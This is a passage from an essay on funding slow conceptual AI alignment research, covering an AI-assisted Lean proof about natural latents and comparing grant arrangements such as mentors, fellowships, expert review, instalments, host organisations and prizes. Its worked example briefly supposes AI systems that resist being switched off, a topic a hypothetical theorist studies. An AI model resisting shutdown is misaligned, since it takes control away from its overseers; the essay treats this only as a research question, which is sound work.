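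Natural latents offer a fairer test. For example, temperature might affect both whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about your skin from the mirror. You can also learn nearly as much about the temperature from the mirror or your skin alone as from both together. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either, so Wentworth and Lorell call it a stochastic natural latent. They suspected that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one, which an observer can work out almost exactly from either observation. Here the deterministic latent might be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, provided the same range gives you goose pimples.

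The conjecture matters because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones are easier to build a theory on. In August 2025, after about four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). One reader, who had begun to fear that the approach was impassable, was delighted to see real progress. But the proof relied on the resampling theorem, which Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood soon showed to be false, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the proof.

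A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a new proof after about a month of working with AI models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Call the two observations X and Y, the stochastic latent V and the deterministic one D. The theorem says that for any V there is a D such that:

I(X;Y | D) + H(D | X) + H(D | Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y | V) + I(V;X | Y) + I(V;Y | X)]

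Each term measures how far a latent falls short of one of the conditions. I(X;Y | D) is the information the mirror and the skin give about each other once D is known, and H(D | X) is the uncertainty about D that remains after seeing only the mirror. The right-hand side is the sum of the corresponding errors for V, multiplied by a constant C.

Lorell's proof gave a constant of 1,771, and further work with AI reduced it to 96. Numerical tests suggest the true value is around 2. If V has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees only that D's error is below 18 bits. That is worthless with two yes-or-no observations, because even a label that never changes has an error of at most 1 bit. A constant of 96 is barely better, at 0.96 bits, while a constant of 2 would guarantee an error of at most 0.02 bits.

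The change is still remarkable for a grantee. Two experienced researchers had been stuck on a problem for much of a year, and one of them solved it in a month with AI models, without needing any AI company to care about natural abstractions. This supports Wentworth's reply to Jurkovic. It also supports his point about skill, since another researcher had spent about three weeks trying to get the same result from Anthropic's Fable and gave up after the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times.

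If a proof that used to take two years now takes a few months, much formal research will no longer be slow relative to the length of a grant. A theorist could also produce a result that a funder can trust. One reader had independently written the conjecture in Lean and connected the new proof to that version, so they didn't need to trust any AI output. This partly answers the worry that an AI system doing alignment research might itself be misaligned, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

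### What it has changed for conceptual work

The proof showed Lorell that the conjecture was true but not why. He called the proof unfit "for even impolite human company" and had no idea why such a simple statement was so hard to prove. A shorter proof with a smaller constant might explain more. Having a proof without an explanation is unusual for mathematicians and awkward for deconfusion work, which aims at understanding.

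The theorem also doesn't show that natural latents are a good account of concepts. One person who helped extend it said they didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research on natural abstractions, and that they had kept going partly because it was a fun challenge. A renewal application could truthfully describe the result as a machine-checked solution to a problem that the people who posed it had failed to solve, and a funder might easily overrate the result.

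Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, drew a similar distinction in 2025. He thought AI could automate alignment research most easily where people can check the results with experiments or formal proofs. In conceptual research, people mostly have to judge answers by thinking them through, and human experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He still hoped automated experiments would help, for example by testing ways to supervise AI systems whose work people find hard to judge.

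In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth likewise expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because people have to distinguish real progress from convincing nonsense, so he planned to stay focused on the foundations until very late. In the summer of 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. He also said it had failed on other major problems, but the Navier–Stokes result followed, so the rest of his remark may soon be outdated too.

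There are already small signs of AI helping to choose the question. Another reader of Lorell's post wanted a stronger theorem, in which D would have to do at least as well as V on the first condition alone. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. In the model's example, a random label that reveals X only 1% of the time removes 1% of the connection between X and Y and incurs 1% of the penalty, while a deterministic label has to incur the full penalty to remove any of the connection. The model then suggested a different way to strengthen the theorem. The reader agreed that the original idea was false, though they already had a weaker version in mind.

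This conceptual help was useful, but it came after years of work had produced exact definitions to argue about. Knowing what to ask an AI system is harder when the definitions are in doubt. A theorist can ask for ten definitions of "goal" and counterexamples to each, and will probably get them within the hour, but someone still has to decide whether a definition that survives the counterexamples describes what people were worried about.

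*You should delay engineering-heavy research* argues that if AI will soon make a piece of technical work much faster, there is little reason to do it now unless the timing matters. Similarly, a space probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because it would have better engines. The argument may also apply to proofs, and a theorist could reasonably put off a long calculation. There is less reason to put off choosing the definitions, because someone will need to specify what the better models should prove.

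## Ways to fund slow work and keep it accountable

Funders have several alternatives to renewing a grant every six months based on published work. These differ in who judges the research, what the judges see, how often they review it and which mistakes they are likely to make.

| Arrangement | Who judges | On what material | How often | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short renewable grant | A grantmaker | An application and published work | Every 6 to 12 months | Stopping good work that is slow |
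| Two years with a mentor | An experienced researcher | Conversations with the grantee | Occasionally, with a funding decision after two years | Backing people who think like the mentor |
| Private expert review | Specialists the funder trusts | Unfinished work | Every few weeks or months | Favouring people the specialists know |
| PhD fellowship | Mainly the student's adviser | Research, plus a one-page report to the funder | Yearly, for the funder | Missing a drift towards the adviser's interests |
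| Instalments | The funder | Progress against agreed milestones | At each payment | Rewarding safe milestones |
| Host organisation | Its research leaders | Everyday work | Continuously | Spreading one set of tastes |
| Prize | A panel | Finished work | Once | Excluding people who can't afford to wait |

### Two years with a mentor

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would give much of the grantmaker's job to established alignment researchers. Each researcher would get about five tokens and could use each one to fund a person of their choice for two years, with no questions from the funder. The researcher would offer "low-bandwidth mentorship", presumably an occasional conversation. Support could continue if the newcomer's thinking was developing well.

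With 20 such researchers and stipends of $100,000 a year, the tokens would cost $20 million, about what Oliver Habryka expected Lightcone Commons to distribute in its first round.

In a discussion with Jeremy Gillen, Benson-Tilsen gave some idea of what good development looks like. Gillen had spent too long searching for new ideas while misunderstanding the main constraints on alignment, and he wanted newcomers to start with existing agent foundations research. Benson-Tilsen thought most of that literature was unnecessary and that many people who study it miss its lessons. A better sign of development was whether someone kept asking why a question had seemed worth investigating and what answering it would let people do. A mentor could notice this within a few months, even if all the newcomer's definitions had failed.

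Ryan Kidd helps run the MATS training programme and had a budget to give away on Manifund. Even with far more money, Kidd didn't think it was clearly right to give talented young researchers one to three years of funding with no questions asked. They might lack mentorship, useful feedback and other research support, and some would need access to the leading AI models.

This objection is stronger against a stipend alone than against Benson-Tilsen's plan, which includes a mentor. But an occasional conversation may not be enough for someone who works alone for two years, and a researcher who used all five tokens would have five people to keep up with. Good mentors are also scarce. Rohin Shah has observed that they end up spending their time with the strongest candidates, which leaves weaker ones without the help that would make them worth funding.

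It's also unclear whether mentors would spend a year watching a newcomer's thinking develop before the two-year grant starts or during it. If the year comes first, the newcomer needs another source of income. If it is part of the grant, mentors have to choose people based on much less evidence.

### PhDs and one-page reports

Kidd thought that paying a motivated young person for three years without a plan sounded a lot like funding more exploratory PhDs. A student with a hands-off adviser can usually count on three to five years of funding, long enough to try two or more risky projects. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, asks the fellowship's students for a progress report of about one page each year.

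A page a year takes almost no time to write, but the funder can't learn much from it. The fellowship relies mainly on the adviser, who must confirm in advance that they will support the student's work on AI safety. Benson-Tilsen called this requirement extremely reasonable but worried that professors would agree just to get a funded student. Benson-Tilsen knew about a dozen professors on the institute's list at least slightly, and guessed that perhaps "1.5" of them would be happy to supervise real exploration. Another commenter could recommend three or four, provided they agreed from the start that the student needn't publish. Both figures are guesses, but neither suggests that many theorists could use this route.

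Benson-Tilsen also objected to the fellowship's request for a technical specification of the research, since nobody can yet specify a new approach to alignment. Funders could instead state in writing that they are paying for new approaches, that journals and professors can't judge whether the student has found one, and that academic papers are optional. This might protect a student from some of the pressure to publish, but the student would still need the department's approval to graduate.

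### Private expert review

In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used a less formal arrangement. It gave Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel an eighteen-month grant to study self-reference, with regular reports to MIRI, which already knew his work well enough to have offered him an internship. At $20,000 a year, the grant was a cheap way to fund slow work, but few people could live on that without other income.

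In the same round, Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics PhD student, received $20,000 for deconfusion research on how to describe complex systems at different scales. He planned to publish a paper, which MIRI researchers would evaluate to help him decide what to do next. The fund's descriptions cover only the plans for these two grants, so they don't show whether the feedback changed either project.

Private criticism can improve theoretical work. Benson-Tilsen has described how the logical induction paper went through several rounds of writing and review, in which other people pointed out wrong or unclear parts of the drafts. But if a reviewer also decides whether the author gets paid, the author has a reason to show them only the better notes. A funder could reduce this problem by asking the reviewer for a short opinion once a year and keeping the other conversations confidential.

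The larger drawback is that private review favours people with connections. Alex Zhu, the LTFF manager who recommended both grants, wrote up four grants in that round and disclosed personal ties to three of the recipients. Siegenfeld was a friend from university, another had once shared a house with Zhu, and the third, Stag Lynn, was living with Zhu at the time.

The fund had some safeguards. Managers flagged possible conflicts of interest in a shared spreadsheet, and their colleagues considered whether those managers should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. Habryka added a separate assessment of Lynn, and Benson-Tilsen, then at MIRI, had independently recommended Siegenfeld. Friends may also know things about a researcher that no application would reveal. But these safeguards can't help a theorist whom nobody in the network has met.

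Specialists also have agendas. Zhu expected Gietelink Oldenziel's work to contribute to MIRI's research, so MIRI was a natural judge. But if Gietelink Oldenziel had concluded that MIRI's approach was mistaken, he would have had to tell the people with the most reason to disagree. Reviewers can also be pessimistic about the whole field. When someone asked why MIRI didn't sponsor promising young researchers, Benson-Tilsen guessed that MIRI saw almost no existing research as hopeful. A reviewer with that view might recommend ending every grant, however well the grantee was doing.

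Paying reviewers would be fairly cheap. If a specialist spent two days every three months on each grantee, at $1,000 a day, that would add $8,000 a year to a $100,000 stipend. But reviewing 20 grantees would take 160 days a year, most of one person's working year.

Finding that person is hard. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* urges Open Philanthropy to hire some of the "very rare people" who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit instead of relying on signals such as credentials. Even less specialised grantmaking jobs can be hard to fill. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the deadline for one recruitment round had to be extended because too few people had applied.

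### Instalments and multi-year grants

A funder can promise money for several years but pay it in stages. Under Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, projects may last more than a year, and longer or more expensive ones may receive later payments only if they make progress. Grantees send brief updates on their spending and their progress toward agreed milestones.

This differs from renewal because the grantee isn't competing with new applicants each time. The funder has already set the money aside and needs a reason to withhold it. The funder and grantee can also agree at the start on what will count as progress, which is better than finding out at the end of a grant.

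Milestones for conceptual work are hard to choose. A theorist who promises a working definition within nine months has a reason to pick an easy concept. Promising to test several definitions is safer, because the theorist can keep that promise even if every definition fails. A grantee who discovers that the original question was a bad one should also be able to change the milestones without losing the next payment.

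Most theorists of agency couldn't use Foresight's programme, because it accepts individuals only for work on security technologies, automated research and forecasting, interactions among multiple AI systems, and neurotechnology. Foresight has also said it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

Other multi-year funding is also tied to a subject. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offered one- to two-year grants of up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, invited independent researchers to apply. The smaller tier could support a theorist comfortably for two years, but the research had to be about the risks from many AI agents interacting. Someone studying what it means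 for a single system to have a goal might have had to change the question to qualify.

The UK's Alignment Project has a broader remit, and its projects include work in mathematics and learning theory. UK AISI says the first round funded more than 60 projects, which works out at an average of roughly £450,000 each. The maximum was £1 million per project. The Alignment Project does most of its scrutiny before awarding grants. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

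Careful review at the start makes sensible use of scarce experts, because they can spend longer on each decision. It suits a theorist who already has a clear proposal better than one still working out the question. The criteria included feasibility and "actionability", and shortlisted applicants had to explain how their work would lead to a useful outcome. It is too early to say whether these grants will produce good conceptual research.

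Some organisations have received longer funding commitments with fewer conditions on what they study. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750, the largest in its history, led by Open Philanthropy. Within the first year, MIRI said that its main private research programme had largely failed. The guaranteed money evidently didn't stop the researchers from admitting this, and may have made it easier. MIRI could move people to other work, whereas an independent grantee who admits failure two months before a renewal may be out of a job.

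### A host organisation

Funders can also support an organisation and let it decide which researchers to fund. PIBBSS, for example, helps academics from other disciplines develop new approaches to AI safety. One of them, Adam Shai, used ideas from computational mechanics to study how AI models represent the world. Another, Gabriel Weil, worked on making AI companies legally liable for harm.

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 on Manifund in 2024 and explained the decision in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Kidd wanted more support for speculative research but didn't know how to evaluate it, and trusted PIBBSS to do so. People who can connect exploratory theory with experiments often take years to develop. Kidd thought the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months, whereas MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension.

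Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories that never led to anything tangible because no experiments guided them. She thought that researchers who rely on theory alone are badly placed to know what to study next, or even whether they are making progress. She still wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious theory, but thought that 10 to 15% of its fellows should work on experiments with machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry that the organisation was losing its character.

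Ammann hoped PIBBSS could take very early ideas and develop them until there was enough legible evidence to persuade other funders. That would solve much of the renewal problem, because colleagues could judge an idea before outsiders could. But PIBBSS has to raise money too. Kidd worried that it was moving towards mainstream research on how AI models work internally, which might attract more funding, and encouraged it to stay weird. If donors prefer familiar research, a host organisation may push its theorists towards it.

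A host can also impose its own tastes. Lucas Teixeira, who became PIBBSS's research director, prefers quick experiments on current AI systems to the older approach of moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Adam Scholl questioned whether scientists such as Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback from existing systems. He asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them, and Teixeira thought it would.

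Teixeira also said that the longer-term affiliate programme was more closely tied to the preferences of the staff who ran it. The summer fellowship was more open to unusual ideas because it had a selection committee and let individual mentors make the final choice. Several judges with different tastes help protect theorists, but here the people who stayed longer had less of that protection.

### Exit grants and prizes

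An exit grant pays a researcher for a few months after a funder decides not to renew their grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its departing biologists two years of funding, but even six months would give an independent grantee time to find a job or another funder.

It might also produce more honest write-ups, because a theorist who has already lost the renewal has less to gain by hiding failed definitions. The funder could ask for a final report on every approach that failed. Some grantees would still worry about how the report looked to employers.

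Exit grants are expensive if a funder refuses many people. Giving ten people a year $50,000 each for six months of support would cost as much as five new one-year stipends. Exit grants also change what people choose to work on only if the funder firmly commits to them in advance. In the online discussion of Open Philanthropy's transition funding, one commenter advised people to largely discount promises of future grants or exit grants, because funders' priorities change. The commenter suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding at the start, or finding a second funder willing to take over.

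Prizes avoid the problem of judging unfinished work, because a panel can compare finished proposals instead of guessing who will eventually have a good idea. They have been used for conceptual alignment research, as in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF brought the contest's winners together in 2022 at a research retreat that cost $72,000.

Prizes give researchers no income while they work, and they might not win. Someone with savings or a university salary can spend two years on a question and submit the answer, while an independent grantee would need another source of income. Contests with short deadlines also reward people who already have an idea or can quickly come up with one.

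Certificates of impact are a related scheme that lets people buy the credit for a project. Lynn considered introducing them to the field as part of a $23,000 LTFF grant for a year of learning new skills. In principle, an investor could pay a theorist now in return for a certificate, then sell it to a charitable funder if the research succeeded. But the investor would have to predict which unfinished projects would succeed, so someone would still need to understand the theorist's notes.

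### Supporting fewer people for longer

All these forms of long support fund fewer people for the same money. Suppose a funder has $4 million to spend over two years and pays stipends of $100,000 a year. It can give two-year grants to 20 people. If it instead funds 20 people at a time on six-month grants, renewing half of them each term and replacing the rest, it will support 50 people over the two years, but only two or three of the original 20 will stay for the whole period.

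The two-year grants therefore leave 30 newcomers without a chance, some of whom might have been better than the people the funder chose at the start. A funder that knows little about its applicants has a good reason to try more of them.

A funder could compromise by giving 40 people six-month trials, which would cost $2 million, then using the rest of its budget to fund the best 13 for another eighteen months. But it would have to choose the 13 when most researchers doing slow work had little to show.

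Ryan Carey argues that job security can be a cheap benefit to offer established people. Some have never been refused a grant and would probably return any money they didn't need, so committing to fund them for longer wastes little. Carey also thinks grantmakers may overlook the value of job security because they usually have permanent jobs.

### One theorist under different arrangements

Suppose a theorist, Noor, wants to spend two years looking for a definition of "goal" that predicts which AI systems will resist being switched off.

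After six months, Noor has tested three definitions. She can explain why two of them fail but only suspects something is wrong with the third. She has 30 pages of untidy notes.

After a year, she realises that all three definitions make the same mistake of relying only on what a system has done so far. Her four-page argument is that two systems could have behaved identically until now and still react differently the first time someone tries to switch them off, so no definition based only on past behaviour can tell them apart.

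By the end of the second year, she has a definition that also takes account of how a system chooses its actions, and she has proved that it works for a small class of simple systems.

A second theorist, Omar, has almost the same notes after six months. But he never finds the shared mistake, and spends the rest of the two years testing more definitions of the same kind.

| Arrangement | What the funder or judge sees at six months | At twelve months | At twenty-four months |
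|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month renewals | Perhaps a post on two failed definitions from each | Noor's argument, if her grant survived | Noor's proof, if she passed three renewals |
| Two years with a mentor | Similar doubts from both | Noor has changed the question and Omar hasn't | Two years of conversations and Noor's proof |
| Private expert review | Two similar sets of notes | Noor's argument, which the specialist can check | A proof the specialist has already criticised |
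| PhD fellowship | Nothing, unless the adviser contacts the funder | A page from each, probably with Noor's discovery | A second page from each, with Noor's proof if she mentions it |
| Instalments | Both have tested three definitions, as agreed | Both have missed a milestone that asked for a working definition | Noor's proof, if the payments continued |
| Host organisation | Colleagues see both sets of notes, but an outside donor may see nothing | Colleagues can compare their progress | Noor's proof and the organisation's opinion of both |
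| Prize | Nothing | Possibly Noor's short argument | Noor's proof |

At six months, none of these arrangements gives a funder much reason to prefer Noor to Omar. A strict funder might stop both, and even a specialist could easily choose the wrong one. The mentor and the specialist have an advantage mainly because they don't have to choose yet.

A year is long enough for most of them. Noor's argument is short and fairly easy to understand, so even a busy grantmaker with no mathematical background might appreciate it. A one-year grant followed by a four-page write-up would serve her nearly as well as a mentor would. The instalment plan could serve her worse, because she has shown that the definition she promised can't exist in the form she expected, and a funder that insisted on the original milestone would treat that discovery as a failure.

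Omar is harder to deal with. A good mentor might notice after a year that he was repeating himself and suggest looking for what his failures had in common, which could make his second year useful. Under the PhD fellowship, a short report describing six new definitions might look like steady progress. He would never submit anything to the prize panel, so it would pay him nothing for his two years of work.

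The results would be different if Noor's question required one long proof, with nothing clear to report until the end. After a year, a grantmaker reading her public posts would know almost nothing more than at six months. A specialist who had followed the proof might know which steps she had completed and which one was blocking her, but might still not know whether she would get past it.
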